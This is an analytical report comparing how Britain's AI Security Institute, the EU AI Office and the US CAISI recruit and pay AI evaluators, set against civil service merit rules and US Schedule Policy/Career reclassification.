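Schedule Policy/Career is a class of "policy-influencing" jobs with weaker protection from dismissal. The administration argues that officials who shape policy should be accountable to the elected president, and that the normal procedures make it too hard to remove those who perform badly or obstruct instructions. Under the president's order, these officials do not have to support the president personally or politically, but must carry out the administration's policies faithfully.

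Jacqueline Maffucci (2026), in *Celebrating 143 years of the merit-based civil service*, objects that loyalty is becoming a key factor in personnel decisions while thousands of officials lose their protections. Maffucci writes for the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that promotes a nonpartisan civil service. Two unions challenged the order in January 2025, relying on the law governing how agencies make rules and on the constitutional right to due process (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*). Agencies still began reclassifying staff in June 2026.

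Each policy could strengthen the other. Nonpartisan recruitment gives politicians less reason to dismiss officials, as it did in nineteenth-century post offices. If managers began to favour applicants for their political answers, they would gain more from creating vacancies, and officials in Schedule Policy/Career jobs would have fewer ways to resist dismissal.

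## How Britain's AI Security Institute hires

British law requires departments to choose civil servants "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". Panels apply this rule to each job separately, without a general written examination. The AI Security Institute (AISI) recruits some staff this way, but it has also hired well-paid technical staff under an exception to the rule, using an arrangement that the civil service regulator first tried with AISI.

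### Ranking candidates without an examination

The rule goes back to the Northcote–Trevelyan Report of 1854, and Parliament put it into law in the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. Departments must follow *Recruitment Principles 2018*, in which the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, interprets the Act. A department has to advertise the job, publish its criteria and let anyone apply. A panel of at least two people then assesses the candidates against those criteria and ranks those who could do the job in order of merit. The department must offer the job to the top candidate. If that person declines, it can go down the list in order or close the competition without appointing anyone.

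AISI makes offers in ranked order, as it would after a competitive examination, but the ranking comes from a panel's judgement rather than a common test. A British manager cannot choose among several names on a list, as an American federal manager often can. The British panel uses its discretion earlier, when it decides how far a strong research record makes up for weak communication. The Commission does not require an interview, so AISI could rank candidates by a practical test without a change in the law, as long as the test measured the published criteria.

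Panel members must declare any prior knowledge of an applicant. Ministers may meet shortlisted candidates and pass on their views, but they cannot sit on the panel or add or remove candidates. A minister who dislikes the result can ask the panel to reconsider. If the panel then changes its ranking of the candidates, the Commission's board must approve any appointment. Special advisers, who are ministers' political aides, may not take part.

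A candidate who thinks the panel misjudged them has little recourse. In 2024–25 the Civil Service Commission received 216 complaints about recruitment and rejected 183 as outside its remit (Civil Service Commission, 2025). The Commission checks only whether a department broke the recruitment rules, so complaints about scoring were among the most common it rejected.

### The exception for AISI

Section 12 of the 2010 Act lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission has defined ten exceptions. Exception 1 covers temporary appointments of up to two years, when the urgency or short duration of the work makes a full competition impractical or disproportionate.

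Departments can usually apply Exception 1 themselves, but they need the Commission's prior approval if the person's grade or salary reaches Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service (director level). Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, put the band's minimum salary at £97,000 in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, an article from about 2024. An AI engineer can earn more than that without managing anyone, so AISI needed approval to hire technical staff for jobs far below director level.

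AISI took a hiring problem to the Civil Service Commission in 2024. The people it wanted were sought by many employers and expected to start work about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), argued in its business case that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the rest of government lacked the specialised skills the team needed.

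The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which give a department permission for a set number of exceptional appointments of a defined kind before it knows who will fill them. AISI had to keep to agreed types of role, hold technical and behavioural interviews, and report regularly on whom it had appointed. The Commission publishes the names of most appointees at or above the Pay Band 2 threshold. After monitoring the first appointments, the Commission raised the number DSIT could make, and it has since extended the arrangement to other organisations.

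Under a class approval, the Commission approves the type of job and the method of assessment, and AISI alone decides whether a particular engineer is good enough. Nobody has to show that the engineer was better than other people who might have applied.

The choice of Exception 1 is slightly odd, because Exception 4 is meant for people with highly specialist skills. But departments rarely use Exception 4, which accounted for only 5 of the 461 requests the Commission considered in 2024–25. Exception 1 also has the advantage that a department can later make a temporary appointee permanent under Exception 10, if the Commission approves a fair and merit-based process for doing so. Exception 10 does not cover people hired under Exception 4.

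The Commission turned down 8 of those 461 requests, approved 421 as submitted and approved 32 in part. Departments may drop their weakest cases before submitting them, so the low refusal rate does not prove that the scrutiny is light.

### How many people AISI has hired by exception

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists fifteen AISI appointees for April to September 2025. All fifteen were appointed under Exception 1 for 24 months. They include research engineers, software engineers, a senior research scientist, the heads of testing and alignment, and the chief information security officer. The other 18 people listed, from several departments, were all on secondment from other employers.

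The 15 people on the list can't be used to calculate what share of AISI's technical staff, who numbered a little over 100 in June 2026, came in this way. The list covers only six months, and it omits anyone whose name is confidential or whose pay and grade are below Pay Band 2. AISI has made exceptional appointments below that level too. In its *Response* to questions about its appointments after the July 2024 election, DSIT explained that many of its recent exceptions were technical staff for the institute. A second *Response*, on appointments between 4 July and 19 August 2024, lists one such person at Grade 7, a middle-management grade.

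The share could be much higher than one in seven. If AISI made 15 of these appointments every six months and everyone stayed for two years, about 60 people would be in such posts at once, which could be half of the technical staff or more. This assumes a steady rate of hiring, which one six-month list is not enough to confirm.

Exceptions are less common in the civil service as a whole, where departments appointed 4,498 of 60,544 recruits (about 7 per cent) by exception in 2024–25. Most of those cases never reached the Commission. Owen (2025), in *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*, counted 442 cases that did between January and November 2025, including 176 at Pay Band 2 or above.

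### Applying to be a research scientist

AISI has advertised for research scientists under the ordinary rules of open competition. The job involves choosing research questions, designing experiments on frontier models and publishing the results. Applicants need a strong background in machine learning or a related field, shown by, for example, published papers or technical reports. They must have designed and carried out original research, and be able to explain it to people without technical training. Experience in AI safety is desirable but not essential. The cyber security researchers who build AISI's simulated networks need more practical qualifications, including strong Python skills and hands-on security experience.

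Applicants for the research scientist post send a CV and a personal statement. AISI's recruitment team screens these against the essential criteria, so a good researcher who writes a poor statement may never reach a technical interviewer. Applicants may use AI to help them write, but the experience they describe must be true and their own.

The advert describes the next stage only as an interview that assesses the candidate's experience comprehensively. On its careers page, AISI tells technical applicants to expect one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and two to four interviews, including a conversation with the institute's leaders. A coding test is a work-sample test, the kind that best predicted the output of Brazilian judges.

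AISI also says it tailors the process "for each role and candidate". It makes sense to give a biologist and a software engineer different tests, but tailoring the process to individual candidates is harder to reconcile with open competition. Under open competition, departments must follow the published process for everyone, except to accommodate a disability or deal with a genuine difficulty. If two applicants for the same job do different exercises, the panel has less basis for ranking one above the other.

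The research scientist advert covers three levels of seniority, and recruiters decide each candidate's level during the assessment. If there is no vacancy for a successful candidate, they can go on a reserve list for 12 months, during which AISI may offer them a similar post without testing them again. It may also offer a lower-grade job to someone who narrowly misses the standard. These options help an employer that cannot predict how many people will accept its offers.

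AISI's careers page opens technical roles to almost all nationalities and offers visa sponsorship, but its research scientist advert rules out sponsorship and lists the standard eligible groups, such as British, Irish and some Commonwealth and European citizens. AISI used the same wording to advertise an office job in pay policy, so the wording may be a departmental template that nobody adapted. A foreign researcher who saw only the advert could reasonably decide not to apply.

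Security checks can also exclude people who meet the nationality rules. Every recruit needs a criminal record check and basic identity and employment checks. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an invitation to researchers who work on controlling AI agents, states a strong preference for people eligible for counter-terrorist clearance. That clearance usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest level of vetting usually requires ten.

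### Base pay and the technical allowance

Civil service grades set the base salary of an AISI researcher. The technical talent allowance, which staff receive as ordinary pay, then brings the total up to a target range. The same invitation gives this scale:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
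| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance evidently counts towards the threshold for the Commission's approval. Research engineers appear on the Commission's list of people at Pay Band 2, even though nobody on this scale has a base salary near £97,000.

The research scientist advert has an older version of the scale. At Level 4, the new base is £4,860 higher than in that version and the allowance is £4,860 lower, so the total has not changed. The same is true at Levels 5 and 6. A rise in civil service base pay therefore does not increase a researcher's monthly income unless AISI also raises its target for total pay.

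The change does improve the pension, because the employer contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary. For someone at Level 4, it is worth about £1,400 a year. The research scientist advert seems to overstate the employer's contribution. The advertised £24,624 is 28.97 per cent of the full £85,000 package, but the same rate applied to base salary alone would give about £12,300.

Pay at the top is much higher for scientists than for administrators. In June 2026 AISI sought two equal co-leaders. The *Chief Research Officer* advert offered £230,000 to £240,000, while the director, responsible for policy, national security and operations, would get £100,000 to £162,500. Both open competitions included a take-home task and an exercise with staff before the final interview. These gave the panel topics to explore and were not pass or fail. AISI could therefore advertise even a £230,000 technical post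 publicly, although it had more time to fill that post than it might have to hire an engineer with a rival offer.

### Staff numbers and retention

AISI's size is uncertain. The advert for its *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, which closed on 6 April 2026, put the staff at around 250. The advert for the director's post two months later gave approximately 200. AISI may have lost people, but a fall of 50 in two months would be drastic. It may instead have counted contractors, secondees or unfilled posts differently in the two adverts.

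When AISI advertised for someone to lead its work on pay and reward, it described pay and retention as top priorities for its director and chief technical officer. The person hired would gather evidence on market pay and develop "non-standard" rewards. AISI did not give its staff turnover rate in the advert. Its careers page lists Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director, but not where they went. Two senior departures are too few to establish how often evaluators leave for the companies whose models they tested.

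The exception also limits how long people stay. A 24-month contract that began in April 2025 ends in April 2027 unless the Commission approves an extension or AISI makes the employee permanent. In 2024–25, the Commission considered 39 requests from across the civil service to make temporary staff permanent. An evaluator with a year left and no promise of a permanent job has good reason to consider offers from industry.

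AISI doesn't require long service from its leaders either. It asked the director to stay for at least three years and the chief research officer for only one, but neither period is binding.

### Speed, networks and ties to industry

The main benefit of the exception is speed. AISI gained the freedom to approach someone directly and make an offer without advertising the job or comparing a field of applicants. It did not need the exception to bring technical judgement into its hiring, because open competition also allows expert interviewers and coding tests. The Commission has described how quickly the industry hires but has not reported how long AISI takes, and visas and security checks could use up much of the time saved.

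The drawback is that fewer people may get a chance. AISI's talent team deliberately seeks out researchers and engineers from frontier AI companies, and it recruits at conferences and in the AI safety community. It can find excellent people this way whom a general advert would miss, but it is less likely to approach an equally capable security engineer at a bank who attends none of these events. Some exceptional appointees may have answered a public advert, and the Commission's list does not distinguish them from people AISI approached. Someone AISI never considered also has no obvious way to object, because the Commission's complaints procedure covers only competitions.

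In Estrada's model of teacher hiring, discretion worked best when the person choosing was expert and honest. Unlike the officials who fill most government jobs, AISI's senior researchers can probably recognise a good evaluator. But they may also overrate people who trained in the same laboratories and share their assumptions about which risks matter.

Ties to the companies under test are a more serious worry. AISI says in its job adverts that it has staff from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, and it evaluates models from all three. Former employees know how these companies build and test their systems, and that knowledge is hard to get elsewhere. They may also have friends there, own shares or hope to return, and a two-year contract means they may soon need another job. An examination would not solve this, because the highest scorer could also come from one of these companies. Rules on shareholdings,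 later employment and who may test which company's models would deal with it more directly.

DSIT is mostly responsible for checking such ties. The Civil Service Commission reviewed exceptions that departments had made without its approval in summer 2024. It was largely satisfied but found that some lacked full justification. It recommended, among other changes, that departments' approval forms include a thorough check for conflicts of interest. When it asked about progress in December 2025, only about half of organisations had fully carried out the recommendations, according to its *Exceptions* page. The Commission's audit for 2024–25 rated DSIT's recruitment "fair", the second of four grades. Auditors looked at six competitions and six exceptions for each department they fully audited, and those from DSIT may not have included any from AISI.

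Exceptions can also be used to appoint political allies. After controversial appointments in 2024, including one to a senior post at DSIT, the Institute for Government, a think tank, pointed out that the recruitment principles set no process for using exceptions to appoint politically aligned candidates. AISI's class approval leaves less room for this than a single exceptional appointment would, because it limits the types of role and requires a technical interview.

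Owen responds to concerns about quality by saying that the Commission helped AISI "not by lowering standards, but by applying the Recruitment Principles with judgement". The interviews and reporting partly support this claim, because AISI could not give a job to a friend without assessing them. But Owen was defending an arrangement that the Commission had approved, and the safeguards cover how AISI hires, not how well its recruits perform. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology adviser, credits the process with bringing in "world-class AI specialists", but she works for the organisation that chose them.

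Neither the Commission's reports nor AISI's adverts compare the work of people hired by exception with that of people who won an open competition. They also don't show whether people who do well in AISI's interviews or coding tests later do good evaluation work. AISI could begin to find out by comparing its staff performance ratings with each person's entry route and assessment results. It already collects feedback on staff from their colleagues and uses panels to make ratings consistent across teams. The ratings would still be colleagues' opinions, so repeat tests by a second team would give a better measure.

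## How the EU AI Office hires

The European Union recruits its permanent officials through competitive examinations, and the latest one for graduates drew 174,727 applicants. But the EU's AI Office hires many of its technical staff on short contracts. It picks them by their professional profiles and uses a multiple-choice test only as a minimum requirement.

The AI Office belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and opened in June 2024. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which has no equivalent in Britain. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to advanced models from the companies that make them, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for those that refuse.

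### The competition for permanent officials

The European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO) runs the examinations for the EU institutions. EPSO's *Notice of open competition* (2026) gives the rules for graduates entering at AD5, the lowest administrator grade. Candidates must be EU citizens with a degree and a command of two official EU languages, but they need no work experience. They sit six tests online:

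| Test | Questions | Minutes | Pass mark | Weight in final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | 20 | 35 | 10 out of 20 | 35% |
| Numerical reasoning | 10 | 20 | 10 out of 20, combined with abstract | None |
| Abstract reasoning | 10 | 10 | See numerical | None |
| Knowledge of the EU | 30 | 40 | 15 out of 30 | 25% |
| Digital skills | 40 | 30 | 20 out of 40 | 25% |
| Essay on EU matters | – | 40 | 5 out of 10 | 15% |

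EPSO ranks everyone who passes the multiple-choice tests and marks the essays of only the top scorers, normally no more than one and a half times as many people as there are places on the reserve list. It ranks those candidates again with their essay marks included and adds them to the list from the top until it has filled all 1,490 places.

Once candidates are on EPSO's list, their rank no longer matters. EPSO lists the names alphabetically, and departments across the EU institutions choose at their discretion whom to interview and hire. The ranked examination therefore determines only who is eligible, and a place on the list carries no right to a job. Batista Cabanas and Heinz's *EPSO exam* (2026) reports that generalists stay on the list for one year and specialists for three. An American manager working under the rule of many also chooses from a list, but has to respect veterans' preference.

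The weights would suit few AI evaluators. Suppose two candidates each get 80 per cent for EU knowledge and digital skills and 60 per cent for the essay. One scores 16 out of 20 in verbal reasoning and barely passes the numerical and abstract tests. The other scores 14 in verbal reasoning and gets every numerical and abstract question right. The first finishes with 77 points and the second with 73.5, because numerical and abstract reasoning count only towards passing. The digital skills test covers skills such as handling information and staying safe online. EPSO's director, Oliver Salles, told Batista Cabanas and Heinz that it "is not a technical coding exam".

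### Seven years between competitions

EPSO last held a general graduate competition in 2019, when 22,644 people took part. It attributed the repeated postponements to its move to a new test provider and a remote testing platform. The EU's Ombudsman had criticized its older system, and in 2023 EPSO had to cancel and rerun a different competition at a cost of about €300,000. Critics also blamed staff cuts and the cost of permanent officials, since the institutions were filling gaps with cheaper contract staff. Salles replied that recruitment had not stopped, because EPSO kept running competitions for specialists such as auditors and IT experts.

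The AI Office opened during this gap, five years after the last graduate competition. It could still look for candidates on the specialist lists, but no new generalists were qualifying through competitions.

When EPSO reopened the graduate competition in February 2026, it expected 50,000 to 60,000 applicants, which implied a success rate of about 3 per cent. According to EPSO's *AD5 Graduates* (2026), about three times that many applied, so fewer than one applicant in a hundred can win a place. In June, EPSO split the tests into two parts to cope with the numbers (*Notice amending the notice of open competition*, 2026). Candidates sat the reasoning tests from 9 to 13 November. EconoTimes' *Italy Supplies 45.4% of Applicants to EU Graduate Competition* (2026) reports that the remaining tests will take place in 2027, on dates EPSO has yet to announce. Those who applied by the March deadline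 will wait nearly ten months, at best, to finish the examination.

### The July 2026 call for contract staff

In July 2026 the European Commission invited people to express interest in about 40 contract posts that it expected to fill during 2027. According to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), most would be in the unit for regulation and compliance or the unit for AI safety. The posts are for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, but the Commission did not say how many of each it wanted, so the number of new evaluators could be well below 40.

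Technology specialists would develop benchmarks, test models for dangerous abilities and help investigate companies. The Commission listed ten suitable backgrounds, including AI safety, security, software engineering, computing hardware and forecasting. Safety specialists might have experience of model evaluations or red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A biosecurity expert and a software engineer can therefore apply for the same type of post without sitting the same specialist exam. A call in 2024 required a relevant master's degree and at least a year of technical experience, but the new call requires neither for technology specialists.

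The process runs as follows:

1. Applicants check that they qualify. They must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second.
2. They fill in the AI Office's form and register in EPSO's database for contract staff. The deadline for the form was 8 September 2026. They do not need to have passed a test at this stage.
3. The AI Office keeps the forms. When a post becomes vacant, its staff search them for the "best matches".
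4. The people they pick may get an invitation to EPSO's multiple-choice test for contract staff, known as CAST, or to an interview, or both. Nobody can take up a post without passing CAST.
5. The AI Office offers a contract for one year, which it can extend to a maximum of six. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer.

Commission staff first choose the profiles that match best, then test only those candidates. This is almost the reverse of the graduate competition, in which EPSO tests everybody and managers look at profiles afterwards. It saves a great deal of work, but the Commission does not explain in the call how staff decide which profiles match best, and it does not promise to rank the candidates, as a British panel must.

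### What the tests measure

CAST measures general reasoning. *EPSO Competitions 2026*, a guide from the candidate-preparation company EU Training, states that every CAST examination includes the same kind of reasoning tests as the open competitions. Most people with a research background in machine learning could probably pass these tests. The AI Office requires only a pass, so it does not compare the scores of candidates who pass.

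The interview is the only stage at which the AI Office could test whether a candidate can evaluate a model. The Commission describes it as a way to "further assess the competences required for the position". Interviewers could ask a candidate to find the flaw in an experiment, and the safety unit has staff who could judge the answer. However, the call mentions no coding exercise or other work-sample test like those AISI may set.

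The procedure also gives limited protection against favouritism. CAST would screen out a manager's friend who reasons poorly, but the manager could still prefer a friend who passes to a stranger who would do the job better. The Commission does apply conflict-of-interest rules to the posts.

The AI Office can also hire temporary agents to fill vacant or highly specialised posts. In the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2025), it advertised for a team leader on technical requirements for AI systems. Existing officials and people on reserve lists had priority, and the Commission could turn to outsiders only if none of them was the best fit. A panel then used CVs to choose whom to interview, and there was no general test for outsiders.

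This route gives the AI Office little freedom to set a recruit's starting grade. The team leader needed at least five years of legal expertise and four years leading or coordinating a team, but an outsider would normally start at the grade of the relevant competition, or at AD5 if there was none. The Commission could raise this to AD6 or AD7 for reasons such as labour market conditions, and to AD8 only in "very exceptional circumstances".

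### Pay

The clearest pay figures come from the 2024 call for technology specialists, which artificialintelligenceact.eu summarised. This website belongs to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Someone with two years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner would take home about €4,180 a month. Having more than five years' experience raised this by about €490, to €4,670, and having two small children as well raised it by about another €1,500, to €6,170.

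In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that recent adverts offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with very little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but could not compete with what AI experts earn. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales. AISI has more flexibility on pay because it offers a technical allowance.

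### How many people work there

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it opened the following month, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). But about half a year before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 staff, of whom only about 30 were implementing the AI Act. By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. On 30 July 2026 a Commission official put the total at 145, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026), so either the office missed its recruitment plan for 2025 or a number of people left.

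Only some of these staff deal with advanced models, since other units promote AI research and its use in areas such as health. The official counted 34 people in the compliance unit and 38 in the safety unit. Some reports, such as Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), give half that total. That is roughly the size of one unit, but both work on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. AISI has more technical staff than the two units' combined headcount, and it does not have to investigate or fine anyone.

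The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office. They depend on the EU's 2027 budget, though ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the office as already expanding by that number. The roughly 40 jobs in the July call also depend on that budget and are probably much the same posts. Eight think tanks want the Commission to go further and have 160 people working on enforcement by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

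In a parliamentary answer before the new powers took effect, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen defended the quality of its staff, saying that the safety unit had over 40 people and that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). She added that the EU's cybersecurity agency provides support. The Commission can also get advice from a panel of 60 independent experts, whom it appointed in June 2026 for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). But staff with technical backgrounds may not have experience in evaluating models, and part-time advisers cannot replace staff who run tests every day.

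### The senior vacancies

The Commission has now filled two important posts that had long been empty. One was head of the AI Office's safety unit, which was vacant from the Office's opening in June 2024 until the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse in December 2025. According to Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025), he has two decades of experience in digital policy.

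The other post was lead scientific adviser, which would focus on testing and evaluating general-purpose models, according to the advert quoted by Euronews (2025). The Commission looked for internal candidates first, according to the headline of MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. The think tank CFG objected to this approach in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, contrasting it with AISI's early recruitment of people from leading AI companies. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty a year later. The Commission eventually chose an outside scientist, as its critics had wanted. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* announced that one of its professors had got the job as the EU began enforcing key parts of the Act, which suggests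 that the appointment came roughly 20 months after applications closed.

The AI Office has also attracted good junior and mid-career staff. It recruited 27 technology specialists through two calls in 2024. According to Transformer, the office's technical staff include Jan Brauner (a researcher from Oxford and RAND), Simon Möller (from Google) and Friederike Grosse-Holz (from AISI). At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025. So few moves are known that it is hard to say either body is losing staff to the other overall.

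### Why hiring has been slow

The Commission has published no average time to hire for these posts. In the 2024 call, applications closed on 27 March and interviews were likely to run from late spring to autumn. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. This account is plausible given the official timetable, but it is not neutral, because Uuk's employer wants stricter oversight of AI and is a donor to Transformer's publisher.

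Hiring procedure is the best-supported explanation for the delays. It takes time to search internally before advertising outside, and to give priority to officials and reserve-list candidates. The scientific adviser's post went through an internal search and then stayed empty for at least a year after outside applications closed, which a shortage of money for junior contracts cannot explain.

The budget better explains why the AI Office is small. In its July call, the Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel recruitment if it does not get the money. Transformer, using figures from the Centre for Future Generations, compared the AI Office's €46.5 million with the £100 million AISI started with.

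Low pay reduces the number of applicants and makes it easier for companies to hire people away. It also makes the Commission's months-long selection process more harmful, because the best candidates are the most likely to have another offer, though it does not explain why selection takes so long.

Recruits must by law be EU citizens, which excludes British, American, Indian and Chinese researchers who don't also hold EU citizenship. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality is very small, and that many of these people work in the United States or in cities such as London and Paris.

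The Commission also wants a balance among the 27 member states. Baneth doubted that any fixed rule required this balance and described it as an unspoken political wish. In November 2025 the Commission adopted a decision that allows it, after an assessment, to set indicative targets or to favour a candidate from an under-represented country when two candidates are about equally good. The decision forbids reserving posts by nationality, and it would exclude far fewer people than the citizenship rule does.

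Interest in EU jobs varied widely by country in the graduate competition. Italy had 79,343 applicants, while Germany, which has more people, had 11,699. Euronews' *Why are Northern Europeans snubbing EPSO and the EU institutions?* (2026) suggests stronger national labour markets as a possible reason. But Finland, also in northern Europe, had 2,700 applicants, more per head than the EU average. Few applicants from any country would be qualified to evaluate AI models.

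There is little evidence that CAST itself has delayed the AI Office. None of the critics Transformer interviewed blamed it, and applicants can register before they have passed. It can still cause delays when a session does not go ahead as planned, and EPSO has postponed a February session for contract staff.

Examinations may matter more to the AI Office when contracts run out. A technology specialist who starts in 2027 can stay on this type of contract until 2033 at the latest. To become a permanent official, the specialist would have to pass a competition. The 2026 graduate competition would have tested an experienced evaluator on verbal reasoning and knowledge of the EU.

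## The American AI testing centre and its politically chosen directors

Developers voluntarily let CAISI, the American AI testing centre, test their models. Unlike the EU AI Office, CAISI cannot fine companies or demand access to their models. It recruits evaluators for their technical skills, and its head of AI safety has stayed through a change of president. Political leaders choose its director, and the post has changed hands so often that CAISI had no permanent head in early November 2026.

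### How evaluators join

NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, lists federal employment, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits as ways to work with CAISI. The centre is seeking software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, biologists, and people who can measure how AI performs in real use. Candidates register their interest on a short form. The page mentions no coding exercise or other test, although NIST may set one later.

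NIST hires federal employees under the usual rules on ranking and veterans' preference unless it uses an exemption. The most relevant exemption is direct-hire authority, which the Office of Personnel Management extended to several AI occupations in December 2023. An agency using it must advertise the job, but can then hire any qualified applicant without ranking candidates or favouring veterans. Direct hiring is about as quick as AISI's exceptional appointments, and the recruit can get a permanent job instead of a two-year contract.

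Guest researchers work with NIST's staff but normally stay on the payroll of a university or another employer. CAISI gets their skills without having to match their salaries, but the researchers may have to leave when their employers want them back.

CAISI also relies on people outside its staff. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed research and data agreements with organisations including METR (a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do), the think tank RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities. These agreements give CAISI access to private benchmarks and data. CAISI also chairs a taskforce of experts from other parts of government, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the departments of defence and energy. It can therefore borrow a weapons chemist for one evaluation without having to write a single examination for both chemists and programmers.

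Borrowed experts bring their employers' interests with them. Scale AI, one of the partners, sells services to companies whose models CAISI tests. Hiring federal staff fairly would not protect CAISI from that kind of influence.

### Pay, staff and the 2025 cuts

NIST uses its Alternative Personnel Management System, which dates from the 1980s, instead of the standard federal grades. Each pay band covers several of those grades, and raises depend on performance. Managers can offer a strong recruit more within a band without inventing a more senior job. But total pay is still subject to the usual federal ceiling, which was $195,200 in 2025. The top of AISI's ordinary scale for researchers, £145,000, is almost the same at $1.35 to the pound. AISI can pay more for a few posts, such as its chief research officer, and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity system also has a higher ceiling.

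Britain's AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI's adverts in 2026 put its total at about 200 or 250, which implies that CAISI has fewer than about 67 or 85 people respectively.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million, a little over a sixth, because it includes a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which it spreads over two years. The $10 million from Congress would pay for only 51 people at the salary ceiling, with nothing left for computing.

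The staff cuts of 2025 threatened CAISI because it was new. In February the Trump administration told agencies to dismiss employees on probation, who have usually been in their jobs for a year or two at most and have few rights of appeal. The institute was about a year old, so most of its federal employees were probably on probation. News organisations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 people. In early March it dismissed 73, but it is unclear from that figure how many of them tested AI models. ABC News mentions departures from the centre but does not say how many.

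Hiring by examination would not have protected these employees, because probation applies to new recruits however they were chosen. An institute that has just hired most of its evaluators could lose them in a general cut unrelated to their work.

CAISI nevertheless kept some of its best-known specialists. The Commerce Department's April 2024 announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, named Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research on OpenAI's language models, as head of AI safety. He still held that post when Transformer described CAISI's technical talent as widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington. Recruitment was still a concern in March 2026, when NIST asked its advisory committee how to attract talented AI researchers faster.

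### Four heads in under three years

The table lists the people chosen to lead the centre and the present acting head.

| Head | Earlier work | Time in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Economic adviser in the Biden White House | February 2024 to February 2025 |
| Collin Burns | Researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | A few days in April 2026 |
| Chris Fall | Head of the Energy Department's Office of Science | April to July 2026 |
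| Arvind Raman (acting) | Dean of engineering at Purdue University | Since July 2026 |

The practice of choosing the director politically began under President Biden. Kelly had worked on AI policy in the White House before becoming the institute's first director. She left about two weeks after President Trump returned to office and later joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests.

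In April 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, picked Burns, who had worked at Anthropic since December 2024. Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the administration. It had told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

Accounts of Burns's departure differ. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, a decision people attributed partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised where he had worked. The Commerce Department described a change of plan rather than a dismissal. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic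 Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Fall. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve, but said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

Both accounts could be true, because onboarding often continues through a new employee's first days. They differ more on motive. The department gave no reason for changing its mind, and the explanation involving Anthropic comes from the press.

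Fall was a more conventional choice. He had run the Office of Science in Trump's first term, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, and then spent nearly four years as a vice president of MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for the government. He resigned on 20 July. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that officials gave no reason. Axios' *Scoop* quoted a Commerce official as saying that the appointment had always been meant to be temporary. In the April statement quoted by Mitchell, the department had called Fall "the next Director" and had not said that the appointment was temporary.

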